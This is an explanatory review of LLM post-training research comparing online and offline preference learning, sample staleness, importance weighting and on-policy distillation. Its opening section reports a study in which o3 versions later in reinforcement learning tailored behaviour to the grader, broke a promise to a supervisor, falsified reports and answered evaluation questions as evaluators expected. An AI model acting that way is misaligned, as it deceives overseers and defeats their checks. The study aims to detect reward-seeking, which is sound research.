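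The study, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026, is mainly about a broader tendency they call reward-seeking. A model may learn one narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without otherwise considering how its work is scored, but a reward-seeking model adjusts its behaviour to whatever it has learned about the grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

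To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference has more influence. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users.

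They applied the method to four versions of o3 without safety training, taken from different points in one reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader's preferences more, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to any preference in the documents.

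A further experiment set honesty against finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
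| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The separate percentages are less informative, because both sets of documents discussed honesty at length and may have made the models more honest overall. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Training a model to hack rewards also increased reward-seeking. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

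More varied training problems may not remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly also earns full reward on the new problems, so its rewards don't push it to change. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reward-seeking throughout a run. They also warn that asking the model is unreliable, since models sometimes recognized the question as a test and gave the answer they expected the evaluator to want.

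## Offline and online compared on the same task, and how often to resample

Online methods beat offline ones in many published comparisons, but most of these comparisons change several things at once. A few experiments that change fewer things at a time suggest that much of the online advantage comes from resampling during training, and that resampling much less often than once per update is often enough.

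### Early explanations for the gap

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied summarization and chat rather than reasoning. They used IPO, a relative of DPO that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The offline version trained on a fixed set of preference pairs. In the online version, the current model wrote both answers and a preference model picked the better one. The preference model was trained on the same fixed pairs, so online training used no additional human judgments.

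Both offline and online training improved performance at first, but performance then fell as the model drifted from the starting model. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The comparison favored offline training, because the researchers pooled its results over many settings and used only one setting for online training.

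They then tested five explanations for the gap: online training sees more varied answers, the fixed answers are of poor quality, offline models are worse at telling good answers from bad, the pairwise loss is at fault, or the models are too small. None was convincing. Offline models were better at picking the preferred answer in a pair, yet they wrote worse answers. Offline training did improve when its data came from a model close to the starting one, a setup that imitates the first stage of an online run.

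Theoretical results are more conditional. Song et al. (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute part of the gap to coverage, especially when the fixed pairs lack variety. Their hybrid method learns preferences from fixed pairs and uses fresh, unlabelled samples only for the KL penalty. It outperformed DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback, DPO or online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

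*Towards Understanding the Benefits of Online Imitation Learning* reaches a similar conclusion about copying an expert. When the student could represent the expert's behaviour, offline imitation matched the expert on reasoning tasks and on Countdown, a number puzzle. This is evidence against the idea that compounding error generally explains the online advantage.

### Changing only the refresh interval

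Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested freshness more directly on mathematics. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, every s updates, copied its current weights to the model that generates answers. Training is fully online when s is 1. In the offline run, they copied the weights only once, before training began, so the offline samples came from the model's own starting version.

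A verifier marked the answers, and each DPO pair combined a random right answer with a random wrong one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 answers to each problem, with standard errors in brackets. NuminaMath is a held-out part of the training collection, and AMC23 is a small set of competition problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
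| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Refreshing the samples mattered far more than the choice of loss. Switching from offline to online DPO added 5.0 points on Math500, while going from online DPO to online GRPO changed the score by only 0.6 points, well within the error. Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. The gap between offline DPO and DPO refreshed every 100 updates is about 2.6 times the combined standard error on Math500 and 4 times on NuminaMath, but AMC23 is too small to distinguish the methods.

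Offline DPO delivered more than half of the total gain on Math500, which may be enough for a project that can't generate samples during training. The experiment covers only one model, and its standard errors reflect repeated answers rather than repeated training runs. Apart from never resampling, the researchers tested no interval longer than 100 updates, so it is unclear at what interval the benefit starts to shrink. They also ran GRPO only online, so the results don't show how well its loss works with old samples.

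### Results without a verifier

Lanchantin and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request. Two GPT-4 models judged the trained models on separate benchmarks. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
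|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval are between 1.0 and 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals on ArenaHard extend about 2 points either way. Fresh samples again helped a great deal, but the scores of the methods that used them differed more than in mathematics. On ArenaHard, refreshing the samples every 10 updates scored 7 points below online DPO. GRPO was the best method on ArenaHard but the weakest of those using fresh samples on AlpacaEval, so the choice of loss may matter more when the reward comes from a model.

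Training on this task was too unstable with an interval of 100 updates. One pass through the 1,000 requests took only 32 updates, so the model would have trained on each set of answers about three times before new ones were sampled. The mathematics collection had more than 250,000 problems, so 100 updates presumably covered only a small part of it.

Refreshing did not prevent other failures. In mathematics, answers sometimes became abruptly shorter and less accurate when the DPO reference model stayed fixed, and updating it along with the generator reduced this risk. In the runs that used a reward model, answers grew longer because that model gave longer answers higher scores. Entropy also fell during the refreshed mathematics runs. Some DPO runs diverged suddenly, and the researchers reduced this by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that damps its steps when gradients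 are close to zero.

Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer did not help here, though it had rescued some offline DPO runs. The probability of the chosen answers did not fall much even without it, possibly because the pairs were fresh. Using every right–wrong pair instead of one, or combining the DPO and GRPO losses, also made no substantial difference.

The type of reward mattered more than these refinements. Online DPO on chat requests alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of task together reached 57.3% on Math500 and beat chat-only training on both chat benchmarks.

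### A counterexample from multilingual training

Offline DPO can outperform online DPO. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter European language model on preference pairs built from its own answers. On Danish tasks, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and varied more.

They suggest that online training amplified the biases of an external reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and saw large gains. The researchers call the Danish result suggestive, because the comparison covers a single language and the online run drew 16 answers per request while the offline set drew 64. The model also wrote their offline pairs itself. When they used pairs from a smaller model instead, the gains shrank, though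 the smaller model's answers may also have been worse.

### What other comparisons add

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied how each method changes a model's weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to them. The offline methods used four traces from a DeepSeek teacher for each of about 40,000 problems. The online methods used the student's own samples.

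SFT on all the traces and SFT on only the correct ones moved the weights in almost the same direction. The cosine between the two changes was 0.98, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Offline GRPO moved the weights in a direction fairly similar to SFT's, with a cosine of about 0.74. Online GRPO's direction was almost perpendicular to SFT's, with a cosine of 0.025, and it moved the weights only about a tenth as far as SFT did.

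The difference in direction is only weak evidence that the models learned different solutions. Two SFT runs with different random seeds learned functionally the same solution, yet their cosine was only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. Online GRPO and online DAPO, two closely related methods with similar accuracy, were also nearly perpendicular, so the weights don't show a common "online direction".

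The accuracy figures are easier to interpret:

| Training | AIME 2026 (30 problems) | GSM8K (1,319 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.7 | 94.0 |
| SFT | 6.7 | 87.6 |
| Offline GRPO | 6.7 | 87.3 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 94.2 |
| Online GRPO | 20.0 | 93.7 |
| Online DAPO | 16.7 | 93.3 |

SFT and offline GRPO made a model that was already good at school arithmetic worse at it, while online GRPO only preserved its score. On AIME, the model trained with online GRPO solved six problems and the starting model solved five, which isn't evidence of a difference. The same paper also reports 30.0% on AIME for DPO in another comparison, so a test this small can't rank the methods.

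Online and offline GRPO differ in the source of their traces as well as in how fresh the traces are. Teacher-written traces don't always hurt performance, since DPO also trained on them and the model kept its GSM8K score. But DPO used a learning rate ten times smaller and only about 1,800 pairs, so it may have changed the model less.

In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) found a much larger gap on a task where the model had room to improve. The model must calculate a causal quantity, such as the effect of a treatment, to four decimal places from a set of probabilities and a description of which variables influence which.

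The experiment began with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which was fine-tuned briefly to introduce the task. Copies of this model were then trained on the same 3,500 questions with five methods, including KTO, which learns from individual good and bad traces without pairing them.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning only | 51.0 |
| DPO | 52.4 |
| KTO | 57.4 |
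| SFT | 70.2 |
| PPO | 92.1 |
| GRPO | 93.5 |

Both online methods gained more than 40 points, and they kept a large lead when another model rephrased the questions. But the questions were the only training data that all five methods shared. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the offline traces, while PPO and GRPO learned from the student's own samples and could make many attempts at each question.

DPO's poor result may also come from how the researchers built the pairs. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a worked solution for the good traces but not for the bad ones, so a model trained with DPO could learn to distinguish guided from unguided writing without learning the calculation. The study is strong evidence for online training on tasks with exact answers, but it can't show how much of the 23-point gap between SFT and GRPO comes from fresh samples.

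### Why large runs learn from old samples

Keeping samples perfectly fresh leaves expensive hardware underused. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, express the speed of learning as a product:

reward gained per hour = reward gained per sample × samples per hour

Fresh samples increase the first factor, but large batches increase the second. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, using 1,024 traces per update. If all the GPUs generated traces for one update at a time, each would generate only eight, even though a GPU's output rises almost in proportion to the number of traces it generates at once, up to about 128.

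The usual remedy, as in R1-Zero's training, is to generate enough traces for several updates at once. With 32 updates per round, each GPU generates 256 traces, but the lag (the number of updates between the current model and the version that generated the traces) reaches 31. In the PipelineRL experiments, training was stable with 32 updates per round but diverged with 64.

PipelineRL avoids these rounds by sending new weights to the generators after every update, even in the middle of a trace. The greatest lag, in updates, is roughly the time needed to generate the longest trace divided by the time per update. If the longest trace takes 300 seconds and each update takes 15, the opening of that trace is up to 20 updates old when it finishes, while its last tokens are nearly current. Hard problems tend to need long traces, so the openings of those traces are often the stalest text in a batch.

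The method reached the same reward about twice as fast as the conventional loop with 32 updates per round, although the researchers partly estimated the conventional loop's timing. Its maximum lag was higher than in any conventional run they tested, but its samples as a whole stayed close to the current model.

Other developers also update the model's weights during generation. *Olmo 3* reports up to four times the throughput on the same hardware with no loss of accuracy. After an update, its generators keep the KV cache, the stored calculations for the text so far, even though older weights produced them. *Motif 3* (2026) describes the same shortcut, but its system discards traces more than one update old and waits if too few fresh ones are ready.

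### Correcting for the age of a sample

A training program can correct for old samples by giving each an importance weight

w = π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where π is the current model and μ is the one that wrote the trace. If μ had a 20% chance of writing a trace and π has a 10% chance, the trace counts half. Averaged over many samples from μ, the weighted results match what samples from π would give. This requires the probability each token had when it was written. The system in *Li²SAO* (2026) therefore stores that probability during generation, because the version of the model can change in the middle of a trace.

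The weakness of importance weights is noise. As the models drift apart, a few samples can dominate the batch. The effective sample size measures this as a share of the N samples:

ESS = (Σw)² / (N · Σw²)

Four samples with equal weights give a normalized effective sample size (ESS) of 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, the ESS is 0.29, so the four provide little more information than one fresh sample. Piché and colleagues cap each weight at 5, which reduces the noise but makes the correction inexact. Other systems drop tokens or whole traces that have become too unlikely under the current model.

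GRPO uses a similar ratio to limit its steps, but that ratio usually compares the current model with the version at the start of an update round. In an asynchronous system, the generator may be older still, so developers multiply GRPO's objective by a second ratio to correct for the difference between the generator and that starting version.

### Learning from old samples without correction

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, dispense with importance weights. Their method, OAPL, starts from the same KL-penalized objective as DPO, but measures the penalty from the model that wrote the samples. The best policy π* then satisfies

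β · log( π*(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β · log( average of exp(r/β) over samples from μ )

DPO cancels the term that depends only on the problem by comparing two traces. OAPL estimates it from a group of samples and then minimizes the squared difference between the two sides:

L = ( β · log( π(y | x) / μ(y | x) ) − (r(x, y) − V(x)) )²

Suppose two of eight traces are right and β is 1. V is then 0.36, so the target is +0.64 for a right trace and −0.36 for a wrong one. A policy that meets these targets makes the right traces 1.9 times as likely as they were under μ and the wrong ones 0.7 times as likely. Once it reaches these ratios, changing them further would not reduce the loss. With an exact V, the same policy minimizes the loss whichever model supplied the traces.

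Ritter and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with OAPL, refreshing the model that generated the samples every 50 updates. OAPL beat GRPO on three sets of competition problems, even though GRPO used importance weights and samples that were at most one update old. OAPL also remained stable with a refresh every 100 updates. Entropy collapsed during training with GRPO but not with OAPL.

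For code, they used just two rounds of sampling, with about 400 updates between them. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same base model with a version of GRPO, and it used about 200,000 samples compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The researchers could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so they compared against their own lower measurement. They also reported the best of four saved versions of their model, chosen on the test benchmark, so the reduction in samples is better established than any lead in accuracy.

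### Why the uncorrected method works

OAPL as trained differs from its derivation in one respect: it uses a large β to estimate V and a much smaller one in the rest of the loss. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, explain why this helps. Let A be the advantage, r − V in OAPL, and let ρ be the ratio of a trace's probability under the best policy to its probability under μ. For this type of loss, they show that

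log ρ + τ · ρ = A / β

where τ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one. If τ is 0, ρ is exp(A/β), as in the derivation. If A/β is 10, that would make a trace about 22,000 times as likely. With τ at 1, the target is only about 8 times. The researchers call this pessimism: the model still favours the best samples but doesn't stake nearly everything on a few of them.

A negative τ instead makes the target even more extreme. Sakhi and colleagues prove that estimating V from a finite group with a single β pushes τ below zero. Using a large β in that estimate brings V close to the group's average reward and makes τ positive again.

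They propose a simpler advantage, r minus the group's average reward, plus β. In ordinary policy gradients, adding a constant to every advantage makes no difference on average, but here it changes the target. The loss now favors making the sampled traces more likely on average, but all traces can't become more likely at once because their probabilities must sum to one. The term τ · ρ counteracts this push and limits the largest increases most.

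With this change, an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably at lags of 32, 128 and 256 updates, while OAPL collapsed or became erratic in several settings. But the comparison used a single β for OAPL, whereas Ritter and colleagues chose two separate values in practice. The results show that how advantages are centred matters, but not that the new version beats a well-tuned OAPL.

### Fresh samples with no explicit reward term

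If fresh samples matter most, even SFT should work well on them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* while trying to shorten a model's reasoning. They removed GRPO's KL penalty, its division by the standard deviation and its baseline, and gave a reward of 1 only to correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens. These changes reduce GRPO to SFT on the model's own short, correct answers, sampled anew at every step. The reward no longer appears in the loss, but a verifier still selects which answers to keep.

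| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0 | 59.9 | 10,178 | 2,186 |
| 7 billion parameters | 73.3 | 72.8 | 8,199 | 2,454 |

These figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. To test whether fresh samples matter, the researchers also trained the larger model in seven rounds. Each round used a fixed batch of the model's own answers, covering as many questions as 50 online steps would. The loss and the filter stayed the same, but the answers became only modestly shorter and accuracy on MATH-500 fell substantially.

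Fresh samples alone were not enough. Training collapsed after about 250 steps when each answer's loss was divided by its length, as in GRPO's original formula. Sampling at temperatures other than 1.0 also harmed training, because the samples then no longer followed the distribution of the model being trained. The method suits a model that already reasons well and only needs to favour some of its existing solutions, since the model learns nothing directly from wrong answers.

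### Choosing a refresh interval

The longest safe interval depends heavily on the loss and the task:

| Method and task | Interval that worked | Interval that caused problems |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a verifier, mathematics | 100 updates | Never refreshing cost about 5 points |
| DPO with a reward model, chat | 5 updates | 100 updates was unstable |
| Importance-weighted policy gradient, mathematics | 32 updates | 64 updates diverged |
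| OAPL, mathematics | 50 and 100 updates | None reported |
| OAPL, code | About 400 updates | None reported |
| On-policy SFT, shorter reasoning | 1 update | 50 updates' worth of data lost accuracy |

DPO and OAPL probably tolerate older samples because their losses, unlike the on-policy SFT loss, measure how far the model has moved from a reference. Updates also differ in size between projects, so an interval of 100 updates can't be copied without considering the learning rate, the batch size and how often the model sees each sample. With a small set of problems, it is safer to resample at least once per pass through them.

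A reasonable approach is to start with a short resampling interval and lengthen it while comparing accuracy on held-out problems per sample and per hour. If a longer interval doubles the number of samples per hour but the model needs 30% more samples to reach the same accuracy, training is still about 1.5 times as fast (2 / 1.3). If the model needs more than twice as many samples, training is slower.

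Several measurements can show that samples have become too old before a run fails. One is a falling effective sample size, which is a better guide than lag because a model may change a lot in ten updates or hardly at all in fifty. Another is a sudden rise in the KL divergence between the generator and the model in training, which Ritter and colleagues note has contributed to collapse in GRPO runs. Entropy that drops quickly or keeps climbing is also a warning. Sakhi and colleagues saw both patterns when OAPL became unstable on old samples.

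None of these signals is specific to old samples, since numerical differences between the generation and training software can also reduce the effective sample size or raise the KL divergence. To separate the causes, a developer can restart training from a saved version of the model and shorten only the resampling interval. If the problem persists with fresh samples, the interval was probably not the cause.

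## Letting a teacher score the student's own samples: on-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines the fresh samples of online training with a signal for every token, as in SFT. The student generates the traces, and the teacher scores every token in them. Training needs questions but no reference answers or verifier.

### How one step works

For a question x and a trace that the student has written, the advantage of token t is

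Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. It is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student did. Averaged over the tokens the student might write at that point, it equals minus the reverse KL from student to teacher, so pushing the student towards tokens with a positive advantage brings the two distributions together. Thinking Machines runs the method in four steps:

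1. Sample traces from the student and store the probability it gave each token.
2. Have the teacher read each trace and compute its own probability for every token.
3. Subtract the logarithms to get the advantages.
4. Update the student with the usual policy gradient, then sample again.

Suppose the question is 3 + 4 × 2 and the student's trace begins "First add 3":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
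|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| add | 0.70 | 0.02 | −3.56 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |

The update greatly lowers the probability of "add", where the mistake occurs, and hardly changes that of "First". The advantage for "3" is positive because "3" is a sensible continuation once the text contains "First add". GRPO would have given all three tokens the same negative advantage because the trace ended in the wrong answer, 14. Thinking Machines shows the same effect in a real trace, in which the student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores were lowest at the start of the phrases that led to this error, while the wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

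The formula ignores an early token's effect on which tokens come later. The exact gradient of the reverse KL over whole traces would also credit the early token with the later tokens' log-ratios. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive that gradient in *Learning beyond Teacher* and point out that developers keep only each token's own log-ratio. Thinking Machines tried counting later tokens and saw no improvement. Leaving them out also lets training use unfinished traces, which a verifier could not grade.

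The teacher has to supply probabilities for text the student wrote, so a service that returns only finished answers can't be used as the teacher. In the standard form, the teacher and student must also split text into the same tokens.

### What the method saves

Thinking Machines reports the best-known figures, which come from Qwen3's developers. Both later stages started from the model in the first row.

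| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | Unreported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher at a tenth of the cost. The teacher already existed, however, and the 1,800 hours do not include its training.

Thinking Machines then tried the method on Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3 brought the model's score on AIME 2024 to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts with four samples each, then raised that to 70%. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, the same base model after its developer's post-training.

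The company estimates that on-policy distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute than further SFT, depending on what is counted. The figures below are in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and they calculate the teacher's compute as if it were the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Stage | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts, reaching 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| Further SFT, to an estimated 70% | 34 | 15 |
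| On-policy distillation, reaching 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If the SFT traces already exist, only the student's 15 units count, and dividing them by 1.66 gives a ratio of 9. If the teacher must first write the traces, the total is 49 units and the ratio is about 30. The ratio in GPU-hours is 18, because scoring text parallelizes so well that the teacher's share takes little time.

The SFT figure in the middle row is an estimate. Thinking Machines extrapolated from the first 400,000 prompts that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. The saving could be larger if the trend flattened, or smaller if better traces reached 70% sooner. The comparison also leaves out the first stage, which both routes share. Including it reduces the saving to about 3.4 times if the traces already exist and 4.4 times if they don't. That is still a good saving, and these smaller numbers are the relevant ones for a project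 starting from a base model.

A second experiment compares the method with reinforcement learning more directly. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the resulting model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps and, counting its shorter traces and smaller batches, needed 50 to 100 times less compute. It could learn this quickly only because the first run had already found the strategy. Thinking Machines describes reinforcement learning as mostly a search for strategies, which distillation can skip once a strategy has been found.

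The choice of questions seems to matter surprisingly little. Training on a single mathematics problem, with 5,120 samples over 20 steps, brought the student roughly to the teacher's level on AIME 2024. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared training on 25,000 problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts with training on 25,000 that it never solved, and the students ended up almost equally accurate. A student apparently learns the teacher's way of working, which shows even in failed attempts.

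### Combining specialists in one model

A developer who has trained separate models for mathematics, software and following instructions may want a single model with all three abilities. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) combine abilities from different domains by using several teachers. They fine-tune one model on all the domains, then train separate copies of it with reinforcement learning, each in one domain. These copies become frozen teachers for the fine-tuned model. Each question goes to the teacher for its domain, and the training program limits every advantage to between −5 and +5 so that no single token dominates. The method has spread quickly, and *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models that use it.

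The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their normalized score measures what fraction of the gap between the fine-tuned model and the specialist a method closes, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Normalized score | AIME 2026 | IFBench (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
| Specialists | 1 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
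| MOPD | 0.937 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains mixed | 0.882 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 |
| SFT on the specialists' traces | 0.824 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 |

MOPD performs best overall and is the most even across domains. Its lead over mixed reinforcement learning is modest in ordinary accuracy, at 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in following instructions and 1.6 in software. SFT on the specialists' traces was less even. It slightly exceeded the teacher at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software, where a task can take 50 turns and early mistakes have more time to compound.

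MOPD reached the specialists' level with about 25,000 to 30,000 samples each for instructions and software, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 or more per domain. The specialists had already used a number similar to that of mixed reinforcement learning before distillation began, so the whole procedure doesn't save samples. Its advantage is that each team can choose its own rewards and settings, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart.

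When MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, was trained this way, the student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks and trailed them by at most 2.2 points on the other two. The formula in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) also adds a weighted advantage from an outcome reward, so a developer with a verifier can use both the teachers' scores and the outcome reward.

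Other comparisons disagree about how much the on-policy part contributes. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), which tested models that reason about images and video, MOPD raised the average over 21 benchmarks from 69.4% to 75.2% and beat mixed reinforcement learning on most of them. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned off-policy distillation matched MOPD and merging the weights recovered most of the gains. Ma and colleagues' own table also supports merging, since adding up weight changes scored 0.857 with no further training. Averaging the weights scored only 0.328, so the choice of merging method matters.

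A student can also pass its teachers. Yang and colleagues show that on-policy distillation is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in which the reward is log(π_T / π₀), the teacher's change from a reference model, and reward and penalty have equal weight. Giving the reward a larger weight λ moves the target beyond the teacher:

log π = log π_T + (λ − 1) · (log π_T − log π₀) + a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one

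Suppose only two tokens are possible and reinforcement learning raised the probability of one from 20% to 40%. With λ at 1.5, the student is trained toward 52%. In Yang and colleagues' tests on mathematics and code, this method was the only one whose combined student beat every specialist.

Even when each question goes to only one teacher, the teachers' effects on the student overlap. Li, Kong and colleagues found that a student trained only on mathematics questions also approached its teacher's level in code, and that a teacher weak in science made the student worse at science. With several teachers, changing the mix of questions therefore shifted the student's abilities back and forth between the teachers' strengths.

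### Which teachers work

The strongest available teacher can be a bad choice. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5% before distillation to 51.6%. With a variant of the loss that compares the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, the score fell below 1%. At the start of training, the student's KL divergence from this teacher was about five times its divergence from the specialist.

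*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) proposes two conditions for success: the teacher should reason in a way compatible with the student's, and should offer something the student hasn't already learned. To test compatibility, the paper compares two teachers of similar strength for a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, one a larger base model trained with GRPO and the other an instruction-tuned model. The GRPO teacher's most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's, and its student did better throughout.

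Their other experiments used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. JustRL-1.5B and Skywork-7B are the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions after further reinforcement learning.

| Student | Teacher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | Closed over 80% of the gap to the teacher |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | R1-distilled 7B | No improvement |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | Skywork-7B | Substantial improvement |
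| JustRL-1.5B | R1-distilled 1.5B | Lost its gains from reinforcement learning |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-distilled 7B | Fell to about the same level |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the 7-billion-parameter teacher made the student worse despite scoring slightly higher than it. The teacher had learned from the same data as the smaller R1-distilled model, so distillation moved the student back towards that model's behaviour.

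Li, Kong and colleagues place more importance on the teacher's origin. In their experiments, a teacher trained from the student's own starting model brought the student close to its level even on Chinese problems and on chains of linked problems, though training used only single problems in English. A stronger teacher with a different origin helped less. But origin can't fully explain which teachers help, since Skywork-7B comes from a different base model than the student it helped. The successful teachers in the table had all been through reinforcement learning that the student had not.

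Why does a capable teacher sometimes teach nothing? It isn't that its scores are uninformative. On average, the 7-billion-parameter teacher gave correct traces higher scores than wrong ones about as reliably as JustRL-1.5B did. Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the updates it asks for at different tokens partly cancel out. Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*, measured this with a ratio:

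coherence = |average gradient|² / average of |gradient|²

Coherence is 1 if all the gradients are identical, and 0.5 for two equally long gradients at right angles. With a 7-billion-parameter student, it was about three times as high under the teacher that helped as under one that didn't. At 1.5 billion parameters, coherence differed less between the teachers. The main difference between those runs was that the student became more responsive to one teacher's corrections and less responsive to the other's. Each result comes from a single training run.

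### Students that are not ready, and text that runs too long

Thinking Machines calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the text high probability. But Hong and colleagues describe a run in which the loss fell while accuracy on MATH got worse. They used JustRL-1.5B to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had never learned to write long reasoning. The teacher's scores discouraged early answers, so the student kept writing and its text became incoherent. The teacher's predictions of what should come next in such text were uncertain, and the student learned to match that uncertainty.

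At points where the student had to choose between answering and continuing, its probability of answering dropped from 74% to 7% over 100 steps. By then, only 8% of its continuations reached the right answer, compared with 60% when the teacher continued from the same text. The teacher's scores favored continuing, which was reasonable for a model that could then reach the right answer, but the student rarely could.

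The remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's traces first. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the student scored 46–47% on MATH-500 after one to four passes of this training. But after 100 steps of on-policy distillation, the student that had started with one pass scored 45.9%, while the one that had started with four scored 56.2%. Li, Zuo and colleagues also got better final results when they first ran SFT on 200,000 teacher responses, though part of that gain may come from the student having more training in total.

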